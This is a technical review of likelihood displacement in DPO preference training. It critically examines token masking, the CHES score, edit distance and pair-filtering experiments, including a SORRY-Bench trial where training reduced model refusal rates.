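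*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* reports that DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses when Pythia-1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm, but raised the chosen and lowered the rejected when Mistral 7B was trained on UltraFeedback. Its authors believe this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses differ more in meaning. But Mistral 7B was also five times larger and started from different supervised finetuning, and the authors add that the model needs enough capacity. Token overlap also captures differences in meaning only roughly.

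An artificial task in the same paper suggests a cause of displacement outside the individual pair. Each prompt was a single token, each response had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reference model generated both responses in each pair. Training with a loss similar to DPO raised the chosen log-probability when the dataset had few prompts and lowered it when there were many. The method for generating pairs was the same at every dataset size, so the typical overlap presumably stayed the same too, and measuring it in a single pair could not have predicted the drop.

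### Masking shared tokens

If shared tokens cause the trouble, a developer could keep the pairs and drop those tokens from the loss. Meta did this on a small scale, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3's chat format includes header tokens, which mark the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens, which mark the end of a turn. Both responses in a pair contain them. When these tokens counted toward the DPO loss, the developers saw models repeat themselves at the end of a response or abruptly produce a termination token. They suspected that the loss was pushing the probability of the same tokens up and down at once, so they masked these tokens in both responses.

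The two kinds of token seem to pose different risks under the token-by-token argument. Header tokens at the start of both responses follow the same text, so DPO's updates to them should cancel. A termination token follows different text in each response, so DPO makes stopping more likely after the chosen text and less likely after the rejected text. The model stops too soon if the increase spreads to other contexts, and fails to stop if the decrease does. Both failures would fit what the developers saw.

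Meta's developers combined masking with an SFT term and also discarded pairs with similar responses, so their recipe does not isolate the benefit of masking. They may have meant similar in quality rather than wording, since they kept only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better".

Yuan and colleagues suggested going beyond formatting tokens by having the model learn a mask that selects the tokens that best separate the two responses, with a penalty to keep the selection small. Saini and colleagues tried a simpler rule that needs no learning. They counted tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs and excluded from the DPO loss every token type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama 3, this covered about 50 types, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the" and "is". The model still receives these tokens as context.

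Such tokens make up much of the overlap between two responses. In HH-RLHF, Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared within pairs. The pattern was weaker in pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, where 50 to 53 types, depending on the tokenizer, made up 36–41% of all tokens and 47–52% of shared ones.

The frequent tokens are also weak evidence of which response people prefer. Saini and colleagues used the ranking model PairRM to pick the better response in edited versions of HH-RLHF pairs, then compared its choices with the human labels.

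| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% |
| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |

With only the frequent tokens, PairRM did little better than chance. Removing them reduced accuracy less than removing the same number of tokens at random.

Masking also lowered the average cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at every measured checkpoint. That should reduce entanglement, but it does not guarantee that the chosen log-probability rises, because masking also changes the gradients' lengths. In addition, the loss no longer directly raises the probability of a masked token in the chosen response, but updates from other tokens can still change that probability through the shared parameters.

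The benchmark results are promising but sensitive to how many types are masked. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline and adjusts for length, masking raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50.4% under DPO to 53.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.7% to 52.8%. But when Saini and colleagues masked about 25 types in the Llama model instead of 50, the win rate fell below ordinary DPO, to 48.2%, and with about 100 types it was 42.7%. If masking helped simply by removing shared tokens, masking half as many types should have produced part of the gain.

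Masking 50 random types as a control left the win rate at 50.2%. This control is weak because 50 types drawn from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 will rarely occur in the responses. None of these win rates measures displacement, so the gain could have another cause, such as masking changing each pair's weight in the loss.

A broader mask did harm in *TD-DPO* (2026), which concerns sycophancy in dialogue for autism intervention. The method gives separate weights to the tokens that a pair shares and those that differ. Setting the weight of every shared token to zero in both responses lowered the main score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. *TD-DPO* concludes that shared tokens act as anchors that the model needs during training. The choice of tokens to mask clearly matters. Meta masked a few formatting marks to prevent repetition, whereas the TD-DPO test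 increased repetition by masking all shared tokens, which make up almost the whole text in a closely matched pair.

Other methods reweight tokens less drastically. *GAW-PO* (2026) reweights only the rejected response, reducing the penalty on tokens when lowering their probability seems likely to interfere with preferred behavior. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) puts extra weight on the tokens that differ between the two responses. It also recommends penalizing the first token of a wrong passage more than the tokens after it, since the later ones often follow sensibly from the first mistake.

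### What the text alone does not show

The two refusals in the first table share no tokens, so their normalized edit distance is 1, the safest possible value. But a model may process them similarly because both decline the same request. If their hidden embeddings are close, reducing the probability of one refusal can also reduce the probability of the other, and an overlap filter would keep the pair. The smallest example is the preference for "No" over "Never" in the single-token runs. Any two different one-token answers have a distance of 1, so edit distance cannot rank those runs. In a larger comparison by Razin and colleagues on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, token-level measures also failed to identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

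Similarity can also mean that the model assigns the two responses about the same probability. *DPO-Shift* links displacement to such pairs, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* treats pairs with a small log-probability gap separately. *DCRM* (2025) measures both this gap and edit distance, because responses with very different wording may have similar probabilities, and a small change in wording may make a response much less probable.

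Overlap measures also count every token equally. Changing "safe" to "deadly" in advice about a mushroom is one edit, and so is changing "big" to "large", but only the first change teaches the model something important. Common words also inflate overlap, since two long English responses on unrelated subjects will share many commas and instances of "the". Excluding the most frequent tokens would reduce that problem, but it would not distinguish the mushroom edit from the trivial one.

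The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) of a preference pair rises with the difference in reward between the two responses and falls with their edit distance and the gap in their log-probabilities. A pair can therefore score very well when changing a single word makes one response clearly better, because nearly all of the difference is something the model should learn. Filtering out pairs with low edit distance would discard such pairs.

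## Controlled tests of which score predicts displacement

Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance on ordinary preference data. They ranked the same pairs by each score, trained models on pairs from different parts of each ranking, and measured how the log-probability of the chosen responses changed. The changes followed the CHES ranking in every model, but edit distance did not predict them. However, the experiment did not test whether response length predicts the changes, and length could explain much of the result.

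### The percentile experiment

Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random training pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-labeled pairs from AlpacaFarm, both public datasets. They dropped any pair with an empty prompt, an empty response or a prompt longer than 512 tokens, then truncated the remaining texts so that each prompt and response together had at most 512 tokens. The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

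Each pair received three scores: CHES, normalized edit distance, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, which are the vectors the model computes after reading each whole response. Razin and colleagues included edit distance because it was the only property of a pair they knew had been linked to displacement, in work by Pal and colleagues. They added the inner product of last hidden embeddings as a natural alternative.

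For each score, they picked five subsets of 512 pairs. One contained the pairs with the lowest similarity, another contained those with the highest, and the other three were centered on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In the UltraFeedback sample, 512 pairs are about a tenth of the data, so the subset at the 75th percentile runs from roughly the 70th to the 80th. Together, the five subsets cover about half of that sample and about a quarter of the AlpacaFarm pairs.

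They then trained the model on each subset separately, with one pass of DPO at β = 0.1. Each pass took 16 updates of 32 pairs. They ran each test three times, so testing all three scores on one model and dataset took 45 runs. For each run, they measured the change in the mean chosen log-probability over the subset's 512 pairs.

### What the rankings predicted

On UltraFeedback, the order of the five subsets by CHES score exactly matched their order by change in chosen log-probability in every model tested. The log-probability rose in the subsets with low scores and fell sharply in those with high scores. A score with no predictive value would order five subsets correctly only 1 time in 120, so a match in several models is unlikely to be luck. Razin and colleagues plot the changes but do not tabulate them.

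In subsets selected by edit distance or last embedding, the average log-probability of chosen responses almost always rose, and the few falls were minor. The training recipe therefore did not usually cause displacement. These subsets presumably mixed pairs with high and low CHES scores, while selecting by CHES isolated groups of pairs that behaved differently from the rest.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, which they also used for the runs with OLMo-1B and for repeat runs with IPO, a loss related to DPO. Multiplying the learning rate by five or halving it gave similar results.

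The IPO runs are a weaker check than they might seem, because IPO and DPO should behave much alike over 16 small updates. IPO penalizes the squared distance between the growth in a pair's gap and a fixed target, here 50. At the first step, each loss pushes all pairs equally hard in the direction g+ − g−. The two losses differ only in overall scale, which the optimizer, RMSProp, largely removes by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. They diverge later. Once a pair's gap has grown by 10, DPO's push on it has nearly halved, while IPO's has fallen by a fifth.

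The ranking held under RMSProp, which makes the main result more informative because the theorem behind CHES assumes plain gradient descent. In plain gradient descent, the inner products of the gradients determine each change. RMSProp rescales every parameter separately, so those inner products no longer give the exact change.

### From subset averages to single pairs

Razin and colleagues conclude in a conference poster that the "CHES score identifies samples causing likelihood displacement". Their evidence consists of averages over 512 pairs, and a score could rank such averages perfectly while ranking single pairs only weakly.

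For example, the correlation between a pair's CHES score and the fall in its chosen log-probability might be only 0.3, so that the score explains 9% of the variation between pairs. If both quantities follow bell curves and the pairs are independent, the average fall would still differ by about 0.2 standard deviations between neighboring subsets near the middle of the UltraFeedback ranking. The sampling error of that difference would be only about 0.06, so the five averages would almost always be in the same order as the scores. Yet if two pairs were picked at random, the chosen log-probability would fall further for the higher-scoring pair only about 60% of the time.

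The true correlation may be much higher than 0.3, but the published results do not include it. A developer who removes individual pairs needs this figure, because a weak correlation means discarding many harmless pairs and keeping many harmful ones. The failure of edit distance is more convincing, because averages over 512 pairs can reveal even a modest linear relation. The flat result therefore suggests that edit distance had little predictive value for these pairs.

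Training on each subset separately creates another difficulty, because each pair in the high-CHES runs was trained alongside 511 other high-CHES pairs. Those pairs may have caused part of the fall in the likelihood of its chosen response. A real dataset would mix high-CHES pairs with others that raise the likelihood of the chosen responses.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares one gradient step on a single pair with steps on the averaged gradient of a batch. The single-pair step raised the chosen response's likelihood, lowered the rejected response's and had a negligible effect on unrelated responses. Steps on the averaged gradient could depart from this pattern. The paper calls this departure semantic spillover and suggests it as a potential cause of displacement. Spillover cannot be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues produced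 displacement by training on just one pair.

If spillover is stronger among high-CHES pairs, training them together would exaggerate the score's predictive power. To address this and test whether the score correlates with displacement, the developer would train once on the mixed dataset and compare each pair's CHES score with the change in its chosen response's log-probability.

### Response length as a rival explanation

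Razin and colleagues show representative pairs from the ten highest and ten lowest CHES scores for each model on UltraFeedback. The last column of the table gives the length term, n+(n− − n+). Raw CHES would equal this term, up to a constant factor, if both responses had the same mean embedding.

| Model and prompt | CHES | Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | Length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, how to make a fishtail braid | High | 268 | 564 | +79,328 |
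| Llama-3-8B, word problem about birdhouses | High | 210 | 425 | +45,150 |
| OLMo-1B, airplane seating chart | Low | 483 | 93 | −188,370 |
| Llama-3-8B, recipe for crab bisque | Low | 508 | 16 | −249,936 |

The token counts are for the full responses, so the 512-token limit would have shortened the longest ones slightly. In the crab bisque pair, the rejected response contains only a title and the words "Confidence: 85%". In the birdhouse pair, both responses work on the same problem with the same numbers, but the chosen one reaches the correct answer of $32 and the rejected one sets up proportions that don't lead to a solution. A developer would probably want the model to learn that difference.

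For a rejected response of a given length, the length term is largest when the chosen response is half as long. The chosen response has 49% as many tokens as the rejected one in the birdhouse pair and 48% in the braid pair. Similar content alone would not produce this ratio. The formula is most negative when a very long chosen response is paired with a very short rejected one, and the lowest scores fit this pattern too. Four pairs are too few to establish how much of the ranking comes from length, especially since Razin and colleagues selected them as illustrations, but they suggest that length had a large influence at the extremes.

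Razin and colleagues noticed the pattern but did not rank the pairs by length difference and train on the resulting subsets. That test would have taken 15 more runs per model and dataset and shown whether CHES predicts displacement better than token counts do. Edit distance and the last-embedding score cannot replace this test because neither depends on which response is longer.

They also did not test length-normalized CHES in this experiment, using it only in the later filtering trial. The two versions can rank pairs very differently, so the raw score's success does not show that the version they recommend for filtering also predicts displacement.

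Length could produce the observed ranking in two ways. It could itself cause displacement, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. CHES would then predict correctly for a reason consistent with its theory, though a developer could get most of the benefit from token counts without running the model. Or long rejected responses could tend to occur in pairs that differ in some other way, such as quality or topic, and that difference could cause the displacement.

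The confound also weakens a defense of CHES. Its formula sets every coefficient in the theorem to 1, and Razin and colleagues report that on average just over 69% of the coefficients are positive. They concede that a non-negligible number are negative, but argue that the score's success in experiments supports the simplification. If length accounts for most of that success, this argument is much weaker, because a score that ignored the embeddings might have done as well.

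A follow-up could separate the explanations by comparing high-CHES and low-CHES pairs whose two responses have equal lengths. The length term would then be zero, so any remaining difference in displacement would have to come from something else, most plausibly the embeddings. Razin and colleagues have released their code, so this test should be fairly easy to run.

### Why edit distance can matter in one dataset and fail in another

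Razin and colleagues do not dispute the displacement that Pal and colleagues observed on datasets with small edit distances. They say that a small edit distance can lead to displacement in such controlled settings but is not a useful sign of it in more general ones.

The range of distances could be one reason edit distance failed to rank these pairs by displacement. UltraFeedback pairs usually contain responses that different models wrote independently. The 512 closest pairs are close only compared with the rest of the dataset, and many may still differ in most of their tokens. The token-by-token argument about shared endings would hardly apply to them. The experiment therefore shows that edit distance fails to rank ordinary pairs, but not that pairs a few edits apart are safe.

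A second reason is that edit distance stays the same if the chosen and rejected responses swap places, but displacement can change because it depends on how the push from the rejected response compares with the push from the chosen one. In the crab bisque pair, the difference in length alone makes the normalized distance at least 0.97. If the annotator had preferred the 16-token stub to the full recipe, the distance would be the same, but the length term would change from −249,936 to +7,872. Ranking by edit distance puts both kinds of pair in the same subset, where their opposite effects can cancel.

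The highest-CHES pairs also fall outside the lowest edit-distance subset because their responses differ so much in length. The birdhouse pair, with 210 chosen and 425 rejected tokens, has a normalized edit distance of at least 0.51. Two responses can have a small edit distance only if their lengths are similar, which makes the length term in CHES close to zero. If unequal length drives displacement in UltraFeedback, the pairs with the lowest edit distance should be among the safer ones, contrary to what Pal and colleagues' finding would suggest.

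The last-embedding score is also symmetric, which may be why it failed too. It uses one vector from the end of each response, while CHES sums over all positions. Finished responses all lead to an end-of-text token, so the model may represent their endings similarly even when their content differs. The last-embedding score also has no counterpart to the squared length that CHES subtracts for the chosen response.

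CHES therefore differs from this baseline in that it uses every position, subtracts a term for the chosen response, and depends on length. The experiment does not show which of these differences produced the better predictions. Testing the last-embedding score with the chosen vector's squared length subtracted would have isolated the effect of the subtraction. The gradient test, which CHES is meant to approximate, would have been another useful baseline. Running it on a few thousand pairs would have taken a lot of compute but been feasible, at least for the smaller models.

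### Short training and a summed outcome

The experiment measured summed log-probabilities, so long responses count for more. A 500-token response that loses 0.02 per token falls by 10 in total, while a 50-token response that loses 0.1 per token falls by 5. The chosen responses in low-CHES subsets are often long, so a slight rise per token produces a large total rise. This could exaggerate the difference between the low and high subsets. It probably does not explain why one subset rose and the other fell, since dividing a response's change by its length does not alter its sign.

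The measurements also cover only responses the model had just trained on. They do not show whether training on a high-CHES subset lowers the probability of good responses to new prompts, or which responses gain the probability that the chosen ones lose. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* goes beyond this evidence when it describes CHES as a score for flagging pairs whose similar embeddings drive catastrophic displacement. In the percentile experiment, CHES predicted the size and direction of the change in probability, but Razin and colleagues did not measure harm.

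Sixteen updates at a low learning rate also favor CHES, because they keep the model close to the starting point that the score describes. The score may become less accurate over longer training.

Longer training can also change what a diagnostic has to predict. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports that when Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback for four epochs, all ten tracked chosen responses steadily lost probability. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, the chosen log-probability rose in most UltraFeedback subsets. The results do not conflict, because the model, the amount of training and probably other settings differed. But if nearly every chosen response loses probability by the end of a long run, a useful score would have to predict how far each one falls, not just whether it falls. Razin and colleagues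 did not test whether the ranking lasts that long.

### Independent tests

A limited literature search found no independent replication of the percentile experiment, though one may exist. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites CHES in its discussion of displacement but does not appear to test it. The evidence that CHES predicts displacement in ordinary preference data therefore comes from the group that devised the score. Their results are consistent across two datasets and models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the runs share a design, so a flaw such as the missing length comparison would affect all of them.

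The search also found no comparable test of the rejected response's starting log-probability or of the gradient condition, which Yuan and colleagues checked on a small sentiment task. The percentile design could test both. There is no good basis for choosing among these scores until someone tests them on the same pairs, with length difference as a baseline.

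## A filtering trial in safety training

A score that predicts displacement helps a developer only if removing the flagged pairs produces a better model. Razin and colleagues tested this on two chat models they were training to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary DPO made both models refuse less often, while DPO on only the pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores made them refuse more often. But the filtered dataset contained about 18 pairs, and the paper reports no comparison with training on as many randomly chosen pairs, so some of the benefit may have come from training less.

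### Pairs with two refusals

The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took the 450 base prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of such requests, and dropped 15 that lacked a human-labeled refusal or non-refusal. They used 85% of the rest (about 370 prompts) for training and the other 65 or so for testing.

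Each model generated two responses to every prompt. A judge model released with SORRY-Bench labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, the ranking model PairRM picked the chosen response.

Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen response began "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme", and its rejected response began "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". Both then offered other help in identical words, so learning to prefer one to the other does nothing for safety.

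### Refusal rates after ordinary DPO

Razin and colleagues trained each model for one pass over its own pairs, using 12 updates with batches of 32. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, which refused about 150 fewer of the 370 prompts. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Llama had refused the pyramid-scheme request in both samples before training, but wrote the email afterward.

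Refusal was the only goal of the training, so developers trading a little safety for a more helpful model can't explain this drop. PairRM's preferences, which might have favored softer refusals, can't be the main cause either, because breaking ties at random gave similar results.

The size of the drop may depend on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues tried five values and used the largest at which the loss ended lower than it began. For both models this was 5e-6, which is 50 times the rate in their percentile experiment. The paper does not report refusal rates at the lower values, where the drop might have been much smaller.

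### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing the drop. The first was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The second was to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term to the loss. The third was to train on "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench instead of the models' own responses. Various other models had written the gold responses, and people had labeled them. Each gold pair consisted of a randomly chosen refusal and a randomly chosen non-refusal to the same prompt.

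The last two columns give the mean change in chosen log-probability over three runs, with the standard deviation. The update counts all assume one pass over the data.

| Training | Pairs | Updates | Learning rate | Refusal rate | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 370 | 12 | 5e-6 | Fell to 54.8% (Gemma) and 33.4% (Llama) | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
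| DPO with SFT term | 370 | 12 | 5e-6 | Did not drop | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 |
| DPO on gold pairs | 370 | 12 | 1e-6 | Did not drop | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 18 | 1 | 5e-6 | Rose more than with the SFT term | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 |

The paper's text gives exact refusal rates only for the starting models and ordinary DPO and describes the other results in words. In slides for a talk on the work, Razin and colleagues conclude that filtering "goes beyond adding an SFT term to the loss".

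The filter discarded the highest-scoring 95% of the preference pairs. Razin and colleagues report that keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, refusal rates dropped, as they had on the full dataset.

### Why pairs of the same type score high

Other things being equal, the length-normalized score falls as the angle between the two responses' mean embeddings grows. Two refusals of the same request tend to share their opening, tone and subject, so their mean embeddings should be close. Two compliant answers also cover much the same material, but a refusal and a compliant answer have little in common beyond the topic.

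The scores for Llama fit this explanation. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

Length normalization probably mattered a lot here, because refusals can be very short and compliant answers can be hundreds of tokens long. Suppose each refusal has 25 tokens, a compliant answer has 400, and every mean embedding has norm 1. Suppose also that the cosine similarity between mean embeddings is 0.95 for two refusals and 0.5 for a refusal and a compliant answer.

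| Pair | Length-normalized CHES | Raw CHES |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal chosen over another | −0.05 | −31 |
| Refusal chosen over a compliant answer | −0.50 | +4,375 |

The normalized score ranks the pair of refusals as riskier, but the raw score ranks the other pair as far riskier because its rejected response is so long. A developer who filtered by raw CHES could therefore discard the pairs that teach a model to refuse.

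The percentile experiment, which tested only the raw score, is therefore at best indirect support for filtering by the normalized one.

### More refusals despite a lower chosen log-probability

In the filtered runs, the models refused more often even though the chosen responses became much less probable. For Llama, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 27.7 on average, which makes a typical one about a trillion times less probable. With the SFT term, the chosen responses became more probable, but refusals rose less.

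These results are compatible because a model can refuse in many ways, and the chosen log-probability measures only one wording per prompt. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of refusing, split evenly among 100 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.8%. If training raises the probability of a new refusal wording to 95% and lowers each old one to one in a billion, the log-probability of a chosen response that uses an old wording falls by about 16. The refusal rate still rises from 80% to 95%, so Razin and colleagues would call this displacement benign.

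A fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore weak evidence of harm when many different responses are acceptable. The largest average falls occurred under ordinary DPO, where refusals dropped, although Llama's figure for ordinary DPO varied so much between runs that its difference from the filtered figure is uncertain. A developer who compared training methods by chosen log-probability alone would also have picked the SFT term over filtering, even though filtering produced more refusals.

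The paper describes the filtered figures only as averages over "the training sets", which could mean the 18 pairs that remained after filtering or all 370 original pairs. Razin and colleagues cite the gold figures as evidence that the preferred gold responses became more probable, so those figures must be averages over the gold pairs. If the other rows likewise cover the pairs used in their own runs, the filtered figures describe the 18 remaining pairs.

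On that reading, even the pairs with the lowest normalized scores showed severe displacement. This may be because the remaining pairs had high raw scores, which could happen if most of them contrasted a short refusal with a long compliant answer. High raw scores would predict a large fall in the chosen log-probability, but the lost probability could go to other refusals, because training also pushes the model away from compliance. In that case, raw CHES would predict the fall, while normalized CHES would better indicate harm.

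The gold pairs complicate this explanation. They also contrast refusals with non-refusals, yet their chosen responses became more probable. Other models had generated those responses, so they probably started with lower log-probabilities and larger gradients, which would push their probabilities up more strongly. The gold runs also used a lower learning rate.

If the filtered figures instead cover all 370 pairs, the model never trained on about 95% of the responses in the average, and the fall would mostly reflect a general change in how it words refusals. The filtered figures are smaller than those for ordinary DPO on either reading. But if they cover only the pairs kept after filtering, the two averages cover different responses, which could explain the difference.

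### The SFT term as a rival to filtering

The SFT term is more practical than filtering in one respect, since it keeps all the data. It also prevented the drop in refusals. But it raises the probability of every chosen response, including the harmful ones in pairs where neither response is a refusal.

The starting refusal rates give a rough idea of how common those pairs were. Llama refused 74.4% of the time. If at least 70% of its pairs had two refusals, then at most about 9% had one refusal and at least 21% had none. These figures are approximate because the model generated the pairs with slightly more random sampling than was used to measure refusal rates. The SFT term therefore trained Llama to comply on roughly a fifth or more of the prompts.

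This limits what the SFT term could achieve. A model that perfectly imitated Llama's chosen responses would refuse at most about 79% of the time on these prompts, only slightly more than Llama did at the start. Filtering may have done better partly because it removed the harmful chosen responses. A fairer comparison would apply the SFT term only when the chosen response is a refusal. This would take almost no extra work because the judge's labels already identify those pairs.

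The same problem affects the SFT row of the table. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a short refusal that starts at −10 can gain at most 10, while a long compliant answer that starts at −200 can gain up to 200. The average rise of 28.6 for Llama could therefore come largely from harmful answers, which would make it a poor sign of safety.

Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the SFT term and chose the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. At the start of training with β = 0.1, an SFT term with a weight of 1 pushes a chosen response up 20 times as strongly as DPO does. Gemma was therefore trained mostly to imitate its own chosen responses.

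Choosing the SFT term's weight by refusal rate favored the SFT term, because refusal rate was also the outcome of interest. But the best weight for Gemma was the largest one tested, so a larger weight might have worked better. In a repeat of the trial with IPO, both models also did best with the largest weight, 1,000. Razin and colleagues report no run that combines filtering with an SFT term, although a developer could easily use both.

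### Better pairs or less training?

Filtering reduced the number of updates as well as changing the data. With a batch size of 32, one pass over 370 pairs takes 12 updates, while 18 pairs don't fill one batch. Keeping 15% of the data gives about 55 pairs, or two updates. The benefit disappeared somewhere above 15%, as one would expect if more updates alone eroded refusals.

The results with IPO also suggest that the filtered runs were very short. As in the percentile experiment, the two losses should have nearly the same effect over a single update and differ only later.

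| Training data | Model | Change under DPO | Change under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Gemma-2B-IT | −59.2 | −73.4 |
| All pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −48.1 | −65.9 |
| Filtered pairs | Gemma-2B-IT | −45.7 | −45.9 |
| Filtered pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −27.7 | −29.2 |

The filtered results are almost identical under the two losses, while the full-data results differ by 14 for Gemma and 18 for Llama. The full-data figures also vary more between runs, so this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

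A single update can still change a model a lot. In PyTorch, which Razin and colleagues used, RMSProp's running average of gradient sizes starts at zero. With the default settings and no warm-up, the first update therefore moves each parameter by about ten times the nominal learning rate.

The gold runs only partly separate the effect of data quality from that of the amount of training. They used 370 pairs and 12 updates, and they show that a full pass need not reduce refusals. But their learning rate was a fifth of that used for ordinary DPO. Measured by learning rate times number of updates, ordinary DPO involved five times as much training as the gold runs and 12 times as much as the filtered runs.

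Less training could easily explain why refusals did not drop in the filtered runs, but it would less easily explain a rise, since stopping early would normally leave a model near its starting point. Even so, one update on random pairs might also raise refusals. In the single-token runs, the chosen answer's probability sometimes climbed steeply in the first few steps and fell later, and refusals might follow the same course on the full dataset.

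The paper doesn't describe a run on a random subset of equal size or an attempt to match the number of updates. Both controls would take little compute. One would train on 18 random pairs, repeated with several draws because such small samples vary. The other would train on the 18 lowest-scoring pairs for 12 updates. If refusals still rose with the lowest-scoring pairs but not with the random ones, much more of the increase could be attributed to CHES.

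Training on only eighteen examples of refusing instead of complying may also teach a model to refuse indiscriminately. The results include no refusal rates on harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. Filtering raised refusals more than the SFT term did, so it may also have made the models less useful.

### Training on same-type pairs alone

Another experiment supports the view that the data matters. Razin and colleagues trained both models separately on pairs with two refusals and pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, and refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset.

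Over 70% of the pairs had two refusals, so fewer than 30% could have had two non-refusals. This amounts to at most 111 pairs, or four updates in one pass. A few updates on bad pairs can therefore be enough to reduce refusals, so keeping a run short does not by itself protect a model.

However, the chosen responses in those pairs were harmful. DPO was training the model to prefer one compliant answer over another, so a drop in refusals is less surprising. The drop also can't come from probability moving away from a chosen refusal, since these pairs contained none.

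The pairs with two refusals fit the displacement explanation better. Every chosen response was safe, and the model still learned to refuse less. But that run was much longer than the filtered run, with at least 259 such pairs and nine or more updates. Training on 18 pairs with two refusals would test whether pairs with similar responses still reduce refusals when the amount of training matches the filtered run.

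These experiments also test the type of response rather than the CHES score. Pairs with two responses of the same type tend to have high scores, but they also differ from other pairs in that the preference contains little information about safety. The score would have stronger support if, among pairs with two refusals, those with higher scores did more damage. The paper reports no such comparison.

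A developer could also filter these data without CHES, using the judge's existing labels to keep only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. By the earlier estimate, Llama had at most about 33 such pairs, so the 55 pairs kept at the 15% threshold must have included some same-type pairs, and filtering still worked. Razin and colleagues report no run that used the labels alone, so the trial does not establish that CHES improves on this simpler rule. CHES would have a clearer advantage on data without such labels, where a developer cannot easily tell which pairs contain two versions of the same answer.

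## Filtering and pair selection outside safety training

General chat data comes without refusal labels, so a developer needs a similarity score more there. Razin and colleagues tested CHES filtering only on refusals and left open whether it helps a model follow ordinary instructions. Two trials on general data used other measures to find and remove similar pairs. One found a modest benefit that may come from cleaner labels, and the other found almost no change. Other researchers keep the similar pairs and change how the model trains on them.

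### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

*REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make human labels more useful by choosing which two responses to a prompt annotators will compare. Generating several responses costs little, but paying people to compare them is expensive, and people often mislabel responses that are hard to tell apart. Before labeling, the developer runs each response through the model without the prompt, averages the final hidden embeddings over all its tokens, and picks the two responses whose averages have the lowest cosine similarity.

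CHES could not be used for this, because its formula requires knowing which response is chosen. REAL also deliberately embeds responses without the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared six checkpoints from a DPO run, the embeddings of prompt and response together had changed visibly, while the similarities between 20 pairs of responses embedded alone had hardly changed. A developer can therefore select pairs once, before training. CHES uses embeddings that depend on the prompt, so this result suggests that its scores may become outdated during training.

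The first test used SHP2, a collection of Reddit posts whose comments have scores based on votes. Most posts had three usable comments, and so three possible pairs, but each training set kept only one pair per post. Besides the least similar, most similar and random pairs, Zhang and colleagues tried "centroid" pairs, for which they split the comments into two clusters and took the comment nearest the center of each. The table gives the margin on test data, the average amount by which the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

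| Pairs used for DPO | Phi-1.5 | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |
| Least similar | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Most similar | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |

The least similar pairs did only slightly better than random ones, and centroid pairs did best. With three comments, one cluster has two members, normally the two most similar comments. Both are equally far from its center, so centroid selection normally avoids the most similar pair and takes either of the other two. Its better results suggest that the models learned more from moderately similar pairs than from the least similar ones, so choosing the least similar pair may not be the best rule. GPT-4's judgments of answers to 100 test prompts are consistent with this. The model trained on centroid pairs won most often against the starting model, while the one trained on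 the least similar pairs lost most often.

The second test used HH-RLHF, which has one pair per prompt. Zhang and colleagues sorted the pairs by similarity and compared each half with a random half of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Task and model | Dissimilar half | Random half | Similar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
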